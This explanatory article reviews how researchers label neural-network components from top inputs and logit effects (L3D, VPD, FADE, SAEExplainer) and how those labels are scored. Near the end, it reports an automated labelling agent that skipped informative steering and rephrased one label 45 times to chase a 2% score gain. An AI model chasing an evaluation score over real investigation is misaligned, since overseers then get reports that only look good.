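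Subnetworks 0 and 61 form a similar pair. All five of the top texts for subnetwork 0 end in "From that", as do four of the five for subnetwork 61. "Day" comes first in every logit list for subnetwork 0. For the texts ending in "From that", subnetwork 61's logit lists include "moment", "night" and "time", but not "day". Labels based on the inputs alone would be almost the same for both subnetworks, so only the logits distinguish them.

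### When the same text appears in several lists

One text, which ends with Tom "shaking his", is in the top five for three subnetworks. On that text, the most affected logits are:

- "head", "neck", "chin", "heads" and "eyebrows" for subnetwork 18
- "head", "tail", "ow", "spine" and "ows" for subnetwork 23
- "hand", "fist", "finger", "tail" and "arm" for subnetwork 69

Subnetwork 18's other four texts don't support the label "parts of the head", which a reader might choose from its entry alone. Two end in "shook his", and their lists begin with "head" but continue with items such as "izing" and "Warning". The other two end in "look at each" and "looked at each", and their lists begin with "other". A label that covers all five texts would have to be something like "completes a set phrase when one word is almost certain", which describes how predictable the next word is and has little to do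 with heads. Or the subnetwork may combine two unrelated phrases, in which case no short label would be right.

The label "predicts a noun after 'the'" may be incomplete for subnetwork 21, because the nouns it predicts also fit the meaning of each sentence. After "They hide the letter under the", its most affected logits are "couch", "bed", "sofa", "table" and "slide", and after "They could play on the", the list begins with "swings" and "beach". The subnetwork plausibly carries information from earlier words to the position after "the", as attention layers do. The label would then describe the result but omit this transfer of information, which is the more interesting part of the calculation.

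One label can also fit several subnetworks. For subnetworks 8, 19, 63, 65 and 97, at least four of the top five texts end in a form of "do", and "not" is the most affected logit on those texts. "Completes 'did' with 'not'" would be a reasonable label for all five, but it wouldn't show how they differ. It also probably doesn't cover everything subnetwork 65 does, because L3D used that subnetwork on 24% of samples, and far fewer than a quarter of the positions in a children's story come right after "do", "does" or "did".

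### The subnetworks that L3D uses most

"Continues the sentence with a connecting word" seems a better label for subnetwork 76 than "children playing". Four of its top five texts are about playing, with toys and books or in the park, and the fifth ends "a big toy that she really wanted". But its logit lists consist almost entirely of connecting words and punctuation, such as "in", "and", "with", "to" and the comma. The connecting-word label is also easier to believe of a subnetwork that L3D uses on 41% of samples, more than any other.

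This is the only very common subnetwork among the ten that Chrisman and colleagues picked out. In the full table, L3D used 21 subnetworks on more than 15% of samples each, and those 21 account for about 44% of all uses. A few have a clear theme. The top texts for subnetwork 64, used on 18% of samples, end in words such as "want to", "we'll" and "could", and its lists consist of verbs. Most of the others are much harder to label. Subnetwork 82, used on 26%, has the following entries:

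| End of the text | Most affected logits |
|---|---|
| It is soft and brown. It | is, likes, looks, makes, does |
| The plant had green | plants, roots, grass, stems, and |
| finds a small toy car with | no, the, three, his, many |
| on the swings and the | slides, swings, squirrel, other, sees |
| There are books, toys, clothes, and | a, more, even, games, food |

The words on the right suit the sentences on the left, as we would expect from a competent language model, but any label broad enough to cover all five rows would also cover most of English. In this decomposition, the clearest labels tend to belong to subnetworks for rare, fixed phrases, while subnetworks that do a large share of the network's computation often have no obvious label.

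### An image classifier

The same seems to be true of the image classifier, MobileNet-v3-small. Chrisman and colleagues split one of its blocks into 100 subnetworks using images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The reconstruction error was only 23%, but about 40% of the subnetworks were dead, meaning L3D never used them. Chrisman and colleagues also found many of the rest less interpretable than those in the language model.

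The full results show ten top images for each subnetwork and the five most affected classes for each image. "Folding chair" comes first for all ten images of subnetwork 13, which L3D used on 2% of samples. For subnetwork 2, used on 1%, the first class is always "killer whale" or "grey whale". For the first six images of subnetwork 15, used on 59%, the first classes are "kit fox", "tiger", "cradle", "weasel", "gorilla" and "rock beauty" (a reef fish).

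Chrisman and colleagues suspect that some subnetworks respond to shapes that are hard to see in a whole image, and suggest tracing the effects back to individual pixels. The dataset may also have made the labels worse. The photographs came from CIFAR-100, which has its own classes, but the classifier has to choose from about a thousand ImageNet classes, so many of the photographs may have had no good match.

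For both real-world models, they chose the blocks, the number of subnetworks and the ranks somewhat arbitrarily and did little tuning, and they describe the results as mainly qualitative. They also ask whether a circuit that can be described only by its end results is any more informative than the features it computes. The same doubt applies to labels based on the two lists. For example, "Completes 'did' with 'not'" describes where a subnetwork matters and what it affects, but not how the attention block does it.

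### Splitting a whole language model with VPD

In later work from 2025, Christensen and Riggs Smith applied a direct predecessor of VPD to one layer of a larger model, GPT-2 small, and found components that they could identify with concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". These are topics, whereas most of the L3D subnetworks above concern phrases and grammar. This difference may be partly because children's stories cover fewer topics than GPT-2's training data.

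Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to every layer of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they trained on The Pile, a large and varied collection of text. They used VPD to split the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 pieces called subcomponents. About 10,000 of these are alive, meaning that their average causal importance is above one in a million.

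Each subcomponent is a rank-1 matrix, like u·aᵀ in the worked example, with one input pattern and one output vector. VPD's subcomponents add up to the trained weights, apart from a remainder that training keeps small. Ablation therefore has a clear meaning that it lacks in L3D, because researchers can subtract a subcomponent from its matrix and run the model on what is left.

#### Causal importance

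A subcomponent's causal importance is a number from 0 to 1 for each token in a text. A separate neural network reads the model's internal activations and predicts this number for every subcomponent at once. It means the following:

- At 0, researchers should be able to remove the subcomponent at that token, wholly or in part, without changing the model's output.
- At 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength.
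- At 0.3, any strength between 0.3 and 1 should leave the output unchanged.

During training, a penalty on the total importance pushes these predictions towards 0. A second penalty applies if the model's output changes when VPD weakens the subcomponents as far as their predicted importance allows, including in combinations selected to change the output most. A subcomponent can therefore keep a high predicted importance only where the model needs it.

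A subcomponent also has an activation, which measures how strongly the incoming vector matches its pattern. Its activation can be large while its causal importance is close to 0 if later layers cancel its effect. VPD uses causal importance, as L3D uses the gradient score, to rank or select inputs by their effect on the output.

The model uses an average of 205 subcomponents at each token, or 2.1% of those that are alive. Keeping only the subcomponents whose importance is above 0 raises the model's average loss on new text from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. Even perfect labels would therefore leave part of the model's behaviour unexplained, as with L3D's 40% error.

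#### How a language model writes the labels

Reading 10,000 entries by hand would take far too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write the labels. They labelled the 10,000 subcomponents that fire most often, counting a subcomponent as firing on a token if its causal importance there is above 0.1. For each one, the procedure is:

1. Run the model over its training data and record how often the subcomponent fires.
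2. Pick up to 30 of the firings at random. For each, keep the token and 20 tokens on either side, which makes 41 tokens unless the text begins or ends sooner.
3. Make tables of the input tokens on which the subcomponent tends to fire and the output tokens that the model tends to predict at those positions.
4. Put the examples and tables into a prompt, along with the subcomponent's location in the model and its firing rate. Mark each firing token in the examples with its causal importance and activation.
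5. Ask for a label of eight words and a short summary of the reasoning.

The prompt also includes instructions to give most weight to causal importance and to treat tokens with high activation but low importance as background. Gemini should ignore the overall sign of the activations, because reversing both of a subcomponent's vectors leaves the matrix unchanged. But if activations are positive in some examples and negative in others, the two groups may reflect separate roles. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this in some decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated calculations depending on the sign.

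One way the tables rank tokens is by pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log [ P(token and firing) / (P(token) · P(firing)) ].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a token and a subcomponent's firing occur together than they would by chance. If a token makes up 1% of the model's predictions overall but 20% of its predictions when the subcomponent fires, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 3.0.

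Unlike L3D's logit list, the output table shows only what the model tends to predict when the subcomponent fires. A token can therefore have a high PMI even if some other part of the model is responsible for the prediction. Suppose a subcomponent behaved like L3D's subnetwork 80 and fired on "Once upon a". The model almost always predicts "time" there, so "time" would head the output table, although L3D's derivatives identified "week", "few" and "day" as the tokens whose logits subnetwork 80 most affects. Gemini could reasonably write "predicts 'time' after 'Once upon a'", and nothing in its evidence would contradict that label.

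#### What the labels say

The following labels come from the second and third of the model's four layers.

| Location | Label |
|---|---|
| Second layer, attention | fires on word prefixes and partial words |
| Second layer, attention | distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative) |
| Second layer, attention | closing parentheses and brackets in code and math |
| Second layer, attention | code, markup, and technical formatting |
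| Third layer, feed-forward | predicts emoticon continuations after colon or equals |
| Third layer, feed-forward | promotes emoticon completions after colons or semicolons |

Most of these labels describe only the inputs. The second uses the sign of the activation to give one subcomponent two roles. The last two make claims about outputs, and "promotes" is a stronger claim than "predicts". Gemini's evidence can support the statement that the model predicts emoticons where the subcomponent fires, but not that the subcomponent makes those predictions more likely.

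As with L3D, several components can have almost the same label. Bushnaq and colleagues list six subcomponents in a single feed-forward matrix whose labels all concern the start or continuation of an emoticon. A researcher can use the labels to find a relevant group, but they help little in choosing among its members.

### How well do VPD's labels hold up?

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to measure how coherent the subcomponents' inputs are. They showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it isn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The task should be easier if the texts that activate the subcomponent have something obvious in common. For comparison, they ran the same test on the latents of transcoders, which are networks that learn to imitate a feed-forward layer with only a few latents active at a time.

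VPD's scores improved greatly when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored causal importances below 0.1. VPD then did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, and better than transcoders trained, like VPD, to preserve the model's final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues defend the cut-off by noting that removing these weak firings only raises the decomposed model's loss from 2.94 to 2.95.

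Intruder detection doesn't use the labels, though. A good score shows that the texts resemble one another in a way a language model can recognise, so a good label for the inputs probably exists, but Gemini could still have written a different one. The test also doesn't measure anything about outputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues found some cases where the label was at fault. Two subcomponents in the second layer's attention tend to activate on the tokens right after the first token of a text, and they say the labelling method seems to have missed this. This may be because the prompt shows which tokens fire but doesn't describe where they are in the text. Gemini would have to infer from the small amount of text before each firing token that position mattered more than the words. It doesn't always fail at this, since another subcomponent in the same layer has the label "first token of the sequence".

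A subcomponent in the last layer shows a smaller mismatch with its label. The label ties it to mathematical notation in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but it sometimes activates slightly outside that notation, mostly in texts likely to contain it. The researchers could not find a satisfactory description for another subcomponent. It activates on short passages where a closing symbol seems to be due, but they couldn't work out from the examples which symbol. They came across these cases while studying a few specific behaviours, so we can't infer from them how many of the 10,000 labels are wrong.

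### Would another run find the same components?

A label describes a component from one training run, and it might not apply to a second run that divided the weights differently. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether runs differ in this way by training VPD several times with different random seeds, which determine where training starts. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another run, then averaged those similarities over all the subcomponents.

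| What they compared | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, input pattern | 0.52 |
| VPD, output vector | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponent | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponent | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained to preserve the final predictions | 0.44 |

The similarity is a cosine, so a score of 1 would mean every subcomponent had an exact match. The figure for whole subcomponents is lower than the others because the cosine similarity of two rank-1 matrices is the product of the similarities of their input patterns and output vectors. If both of those similarities are 0.5, the overall similarity is only 0.25. A score of 0.28 is far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents, but it means a typical subcomponent has no close counterpart in another run.

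The same label could still fit two subcomponents with different weights, as the emoticon group suggests, so the labels may be more stable than the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the low similarity matters. They think it quite possible that a network has no single correct set of mechanisms and that many different decompositions could describe its calculations faithfully. If so, a label can accurately describe its subcomponent even if an equally good decomposition has no matching subcomponent.

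## How often do the two lists agree, and how well do the labels predict behaviour?

The L3D and VPD papers don't measure how well labels predict behaviour. The best evidence comes from neurons and sparse autoencoder latents, for which researchers have scored thousands of labels against both inputs and outputs.

Researchers began to doubt labels written from inputs alone soon after GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) showed that those neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their labels. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that several input-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on intervening on the latent, so labels that better predicted where a latent fires tended to be worse at describing the effects of changing it.

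Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore score each label twice, once as a claim about inputs and once as a claim about outputs.

### The input test and the output test

The input test works like this:

1. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the component and five that shouldn't.
2. The model under study reads all ten. Each sentence's score is the component's highest activation on any of its tokens.
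3. The label passes if the first five sentences have a higher average score than the other five.

The output test uses amplification:

1. The model under study continues three short openings, such as "I think", with the component's activation fixed at a chosen value. It does this for four values, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 texts of up to 25 tokens.
2. The researchers do the same for two other components, picked at random.
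3. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, reads the label and the three sets of texts, and picks the set that fits the label. A judge that guessed would be right a third of the time.

The input test has a low pass mark. Suppose a latent fires only on "cheese" and its label is "food". If only one of the five food sentences mentions cheese, and it activates the latent at 6, the average is 1.2, against 0 for the unrelated sentences, so the label passes. "Cheese" would be a much better label but would get the same result. If none of the five sentences mentions cheese, both averages are 0 and "food" fails.

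The prompt also includes instructions for Gemini to use words from the label, interpret the label literally, and make the other five sentences completely unrelated. These instructions favour labels that name the words that activate the component. They also prevent the test from showing whether the component stays inactive on texts that almost fit the label.

In the output test, the researchers choose the four values so that each shifts the model's next-token predictions by a set amount, a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. This makes the size of the effect the same for every component, but it hides how much each one normally matters. If a component has almost no effect at its normal activations, the researchers push it further until the predictions shift by the set amount. A pass therefore shows that the label fits the text the component can produce, but does not show whether the component has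 much effect in ordinary use.

The negative values cause another difficulty. For the label "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the positive values produced sentences about epidemics and public health emergencies, but the negative values produced sentences about software development and two films from the 1990s. Half of the evidence in that set was therefore little help to the judge.

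### What the scores were

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 12,160 components: 4,160 latents from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B, 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 feed-forward neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B. They compared labels based on the top inputs (MaxAct), vocabulary projection (VocabProj), and amplifying the component on random prompts (TokenChange).

They also combined the three methods in two ways. In one, they gave the labelling model all the evidence at once and had it write a single label. In the other, they joined the three finished labels end to end. Each cell below gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test.

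| Components | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All evidence, one label | Three labels joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, residual latents | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2, feed-forward latents | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1, residual latents | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
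| Llama-3.1, feed-forward latents | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual latents | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward latents | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

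MaxAct scores higher than both output-based methods on the input test in every row, and the gap is usually wide. The margins of error are about two or three points for most cells.

On the output test, VocabProj beats MaxAct in four of seven rows, and TokenChange beats it in six, though in one of those by only 0.2 points. These results only partly support Gur-Arieh and colleagues' statement that the output-based methods beat MaxAct across all models and types of component. On residual latents in Llama-3.1, MaxAct beats VocabProj by more than seven points. The advantage of output-based labels is clear for Gemma-2's residual latents and for the neurons, but small or absent in much of the rest.

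Labels that use both kinds of evidence do best overall. The single label from all the evidence passes the input test more often than MaxAct in every row, though only barely for neurons. The joined labels have the highest output score, or close to it, in most rows, perhaps partly because they give the judge three descriptions, any of which could match the texts.

We can correct the output scores for guessing. If the judge recognises the right texts for a share *k* of the labels and guesses on the rest, the pass rate is

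k + (1 − k)/3.

MaxAct's pass rate of 49.2% on Gemma-2's residual latents then corresponds to a *k* of about 24%, and the joined labels' 66.9% corresponds to about 50%. MaxAct's 35.1% on Gemma-2's feed-forward latents corresponds to less than 3%, so the judge could hardly ever use those labels to recognise what the latents did to the text.

The input test has no fixed chance rate, which makes the rows hard to compare. A neuron usually has some activation on every sentence, so an unrelated label would still pass about half the time. A latent is at zero on most text, so with an unrelated label both averages would usually be 0 and the label would fail. This probably explains part of the gap between the neurons' 85.6% and the latents' 30% to 57%.

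#### Residual stream and feed-forward layers

Output scores are much lower for feed-forward latents than for residual ones. For joined labels, the gap is 17 points in Gemma-2, 20 in Llama-3.1 and 10 in GPT-2 small. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each feed-forward layer changes the residual stream only gradually, so its latents may be harder to steer with. They also found that VocabProj's output scores were better in later layers than in early ones, as we would expect, since the method skips all the layers between the latent and the output.

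The gap matters for L3D and VPD, which split the weights inside attention and feed-forward layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test directions in weight space, but the feed-forward rows are probably a better guide to those directions than the residual rows.

#### Do people agree with the judge?

Three graduate students did the judge's task for 100 components. A statistical test supported replacing a human annotator with GPT-4o mini, which did better than the students. Six students also rated the labels of 100 Gemma-2 latents directly. MaxAct did better on inputs, VocabProj on outputs, and the combined label on both. VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs than the automated test had suggested.

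The judge therefore seems good enough for this task, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. They also report that the output-based and combined methods were sensitive to the wording of the labelling prompt, so a different prompt might change the ranking of methods that are only a few points apart.

### How often the labels agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked whether the two lists lead to the same label, which pass rates don't show. They compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels by hand for 100 Gemma-2 latents, half from the residual stream and half from feed-forward layers, and sorted the pairs into four groups.

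| Relation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both labels are about genres of storytelling. |
| Complementary | 23% | The input label is "References to political events and milestones". The output label is about days, weeks, weekends and months. |
| Output label more abstract | 23% | The output label covers birdwatching and ornithology as a whole, a broader concept than the activating examples show. |
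| Unrelated | 13% | The input label is about notable locations, organisations or events. The output label is about self-reflection, purpose and generalisation. |

The two labels clearly matched in about two out of five cases. The rate for all latents is probably lower, because the comparison included only labels that had passed both the input and output tests. Two labels that both predict a latent's inputs and outputs are more likely to resemble each other than two chosen at random.

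Input and output labels can be more informative when they complement each other than when they match. For example, one latent is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two labels suggest that the latent promotes "war" in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", though neither label would be much use alone.

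Some pairs of labels may be unrelated because of the labelling model rather than the lists. For the latent in the last row of the table, the TokenChange label mentions "general" and its context. The VocabProj list may also have contained "general" and related tokens, which the labelling model then stretched into a theme about philosophy and identity. If so, two people reading the raw lists might have seen the connection more easily, or might have decided that there was no theme.

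### Using the logit list to find inputs

If a latent's logit list is informative about its inputs, text built from that list should activate the latent. Among the "dead" latents described earlier, this worked far more often for residual latents than for feed-forward ones.

The details weaken this result as evidence for the labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 1,600 prompts for each latent. Of these, 150 were sentences that Gemini wrote from the label, and the rest were random combinations of tokens from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token from the lists, placed after the marker that opens a text, was enough to activate the latent. The sentences written from labels activated it in only 12% of the successful cases.

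One success was a latent in layer 23 with the output label "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". It fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives, and amplifying it produced sentences about game updates and balance. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues report no comparison with random tokens, so we can't tell how many of the 576 latents they activated would have fired on 1,600 arbitrary prompts. The low rate for feed-forward latents fits their low VocabProj scores on the input test.

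### Separate scores for separate faults

A single pass or fail doesn't show what is wrong with a label, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores from 0 to 1 instead.

**Clarity** measures whether text written from the label activates the component more than ordinary text does. Let *P* be the share of pairs, each with one written sentence and one ordinary sentence, in which the written one has the higher activation. Then

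clarity = |2P − 1|.

Clarity is 0.8 when *P* is 0.9, and 0 when *P* is 0.5, meaning the label makes no difference. It is 0.8 again when *P* is 0.1, because the absolute value also gives a high score to a neuron that represents a concept by a low activation. This measure is stricter than comparing two averages, since one very high activation can't determine the result. A latent that stays at zero on every sentence produces only ties, so its *P* is 0 and the formula as printed would give it a perfect score. The software presumably handles this case separately.

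**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural text. A language model rates how strongly each sample expresses the label's concept (not at all, partially or clearly), and the calculation leaves out the partial cases.

**Purity** measures whether the strongest activations occur only on samples that contain the concept. It is the average precision of the samples when they are ranked from strongest to weakest activation. For each sample that contains the concept, the calculation takes the share of samples up to and including that one that contain it, and purity is the mean of these shares. If the concept appears only in the first, second and fifth samples, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, and purity is about 0.87.

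**Faithfulness** is the output score. The model continues random samples of text with the component's activation multiplied by various factors, and a language model checks how often the concept appears. If R₀ is the rate with the component set to zero and R_max is the highest rate at any factor, then

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀),

or 0 if the rate never rises above R₀. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the component at zero and in 40% at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. Taking the best of several factors biases the score upwards, because random variation will sometimes make one factor look better than zero.

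The pattern of scores can indicate a particular fault. One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because natural samples that strongly activate the latent contain a belt of some sort. Clarity is low because sentences written from the label, which are presumably about clothing, mostly fail to activate it. Another latent's label describes its main concept correctly, but its purity is low because the latent is polysemantic.

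#### A high score for impure labels

Puri and colleagues also show how much a single score can miss. The most common score is the simulation score, for which a language model reads the label and predicts the component's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The research organisation Transluce wrote several candidate labels for each neuron in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and kept the one with the best simulation score.

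Many of these labels had low purity despite high simulation scores. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Labels from the same source had the highest input score in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study, 89.8%, but scored only 39.0% on the output test. Apparently, a label can describe inputs that reliably activate a neuron but leave out most of the other inputs that activate it, or the neuron's effect on the output.

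#### How much the judge matters

FADE's scores depend on the language model that rates the text. Puri and colleagues compared other models' ratings with GPT-4o's, which they took as the standard. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating for 93% of the samples that GPT-4o rated as not containing the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, and only 45% of those it rated as partial cases. Leaving out the partial cases reduces the effect of these disagreements on the scores. The smallest model they tried, Llama-3.2 1B, produced a valid rating only 9% of the time.

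GPT-4o is itself a language model, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a rating is right. Studies also use different judges, so clarity or output scores from one study can't be compared directly with those from another.

### Components that read and components that write

A label with a low output score may still be correct. Some components may mostly detect a pattern in the text, while others mostly push the model towards certain words. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent an input score and an output score to separate these roles. These scores describe the latent itself rather than a label.

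One of its examples is a latent with an input score of 0.82 that fires strongly on tokens such as "primary". Its input label would be easy to write but wouldn't predict the effect of amplifying the latent. At high strength, the text degenerates into repetitions of "school", as if the model were continuing from "primary" over and over. Amplifying another latent, with an output score of 0.81 and a low input score, produces fluent and coherent text on its theme.

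The "primary" latent also shows a weakness in the output test. A judge given the label "the word 'primary'" and a page of "school, school, school" might well match them, because the two words often occur together. The label would then pass even though it doesn't describe what the latent makes the model write.

Researchers who want to steer a model usually choose latents by the texts that activate them, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering* argues that this often picks the wrong ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the few latents whose activations correlated best with a behaviour were not the best choice either. Latents whose vectors pointed in a similar direction to a simple classifier for the behaviour often steered about as well. A researcher who relies on the input list can therefore settle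 on one latent when several others have much the same effect.

This division of roles could also explain the negative correlation that Paulo and colleagues found. If latents with clear input patterns tend to have weak or indirect effects on the output, labels that do well on one test will tend to do badly on the other. However, Puri and colleagues note that other work has often found a positive correlation between input-based and output-based scores.

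### Do better label writers help?

GPT-4o mini wrote the labels in most of these studies, and stronger models are now available. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested labels from several sources on two layers each of Gemma-2 9B, Gemma-2 27B and Llama-3.1 8B, using input and output tests modelled on those above. Their results show how the scores change with a better label writer.

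| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, first | 62.7 / 62.7 | 77.0 / 63.3 | 77.3 / 71.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, second | 70.3 / 57.3 | 86.3 / 64.0 | 84.3 / 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, first | 49.0 / 69.3 | 63.3 / 70.0 | 68.0 / 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, second | 56.0 / 69.0 | 77.3 / 75.7 | 77.7 / 77.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B, first | 67.3 / 64.0 | 72.7 / 62.0 | 82.7 / 67.7 |
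| Gemma-2 27B, second | 38.3 / 33.0 | 46.7 / 40.0 | 51.0 / 38.3 |

Each cell again gives the input score, then the output score. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 raises the input score by an average of 13 points but the output score by only 3. Both models wrote their labels from activating texts, and a more capable model would gain little on the output score if those texts don't contain the missing information about outputs.

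SAEExplainer is a language model trained to write labels from the latent's vector. Training has two main stages:

1. The model learns to imitate existing labels from Neuronpedia, the public database that also supplied the labels in the first two columns.
2. The model writes several candidate labels for each latent. Another language model writes texts from each candidate, and the highest activation on those texts becomes the candidate's score. Training then teaches the model to prefer a high-scoring candidate to a lower-scoring one. This stage runs twice.

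Some of the gain on the input test is expected, because the training score is so close to what that test measures. SAEExplainer also beats GPT-4o mini by about 8 points on average on the output test, even though the training score doesn't measure outputs. This may be because SAEExplainer receives the decoder vector and infers some of the latent's effect directly from it, much as VocabProj does.

Its labels also show that this kind of training encourages labels that are partly lists of terms that activate the latent. For one latent in Gemma-2 9B, the Neuronpedia label is "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and text written from it didn't activate the latent at all. SAEExplainer's label mentions the Dart programming language, the file "package:flutter/foundation.dart", the "Zone" class, and the words "async" and "Future". A text that packed in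 most of these terms reached an activation of 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6. The second label is clearly more useful, but a reader would still have to work out what the latent does in ordinary code.

Output scores can depend more on the layer than on the source of the labels. In the second layer of Gemma-2 27B, labels from all three sources score between 33% and 40%, close to the one third expected from guessing.

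### When a better label gets a worse score

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, tried to improve on Delphi, a widely used labelling library from the research group EleutherAI. Delphi uses a language model to write a label for a latent from examples that activate it. It then scores the label with two tasks. In detection, a model uses the label to predict which sentences activate the latent. In fuzzing, the model predicts whether the highlighted tokens activate the latent. Guessing would score about 50% on either task.

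They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 Gemma-2 latents by hand and judged 19 labels faulty. Seven described the latent's inputs too broadly or too narrowly. Another seven described inputs when the latent seemed to be about predicting the next token. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or far too long.

Experienced interpretability researchers then labelled latents using steering and test prompts. On the 27 latents scored in full, their labels averaged 58% on detection, against 85% for Delphi's. For one latent, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while an expert's label, which added that the latent also fires on "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

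Detection also doesn't measure whether a label describes outputs correctly. One expert wrote that a latent predicts a next token related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. The scoring model only had to identify which sentences activated the latent, so knowing what the latent predicts helped little.

These results don't prove that the experts' labels were better. The researchers wrote the criteria for a good label, the sample is small, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did the scoring. A stronger judge might have made better use of the detailed labels. The experts' labels were designed to cover weak activations as well as strong ones, and Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of activations, are much noisier. An accurate label therefore has to include qualifications, which the judge has trouble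 applying.

A score near chance is hard to interpret. The label may be wrong, the judge may have misapplied it, the latent may not fit any short label, or the test examples may activate the latent much more weakly than the ones the label writer saw.

High scores can be misleading too. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an automated agent that could steer the model and test its own hypotheses, but it rarely used steering because the results didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. On one latent, it stopped investigating and rephrased its label 45 times, trying to gain 2%. Both the agent and Delphi did worse than a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label.

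## Why can the top inputs give the wrong label?

A person can read a component's top inputs correctly and still write the wrong label. The top inputs may be unlike most of the inputs that activate the component, or they may have something in common that doesn't cause the activation. A more capable label writer can only partly make up for this, because the top inputs don't include the evidence that would correct the label.

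### The strongest activations can differ from the rest

Suppose a component fires on 100,000 tokens in some dataset. Its average activation is 9 on the 2,000 tokens of kind A and 4 on the 98,000 tokens of kind B. Within each kind, the activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

The 20 tokens with the highest activations will all be of kind A. They are the top 1% of that kind, so their activations are above about 11.3, and the chance that even one token of kind B gets that high is about one in 100 million. A longer list would barely help, because only about three of the roughly 1,690 tokens with activations above 8 are of kind B.

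But kind B makes up 98% of the firings and about 96% of the total activation (98,000 × 4 = 392,000, compared with 2,000 × 9 = 18,000 for the other kind). A label written from the top 20 inputs would describe what the component does on 2% of its firings.

A random sample of 20 firings would probably miss kind A instead, since the chance of drawing none is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three.

#### Do the weaker activations matter?

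The label "A" might still be right if the weaker activations had little effect on the output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this by setting each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero in turn. They measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images, then calculated what share of the total change came from the images that activated the neuron most.

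| Images, ranked by activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

A top-15 image has about nine times the effect of an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total effect. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, where the top tenth of images account for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer. Labels based on top images are therefore probably more complete near the output, though even there most of the effect comes from other images.

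Oikarinen and Weng add up the absolute values of the changes, so thousands of tiny changes with no pattern could make up a large share of the total. The weaker activations clearly affect the output, but some of that effect may have no meaning for a label to describe.

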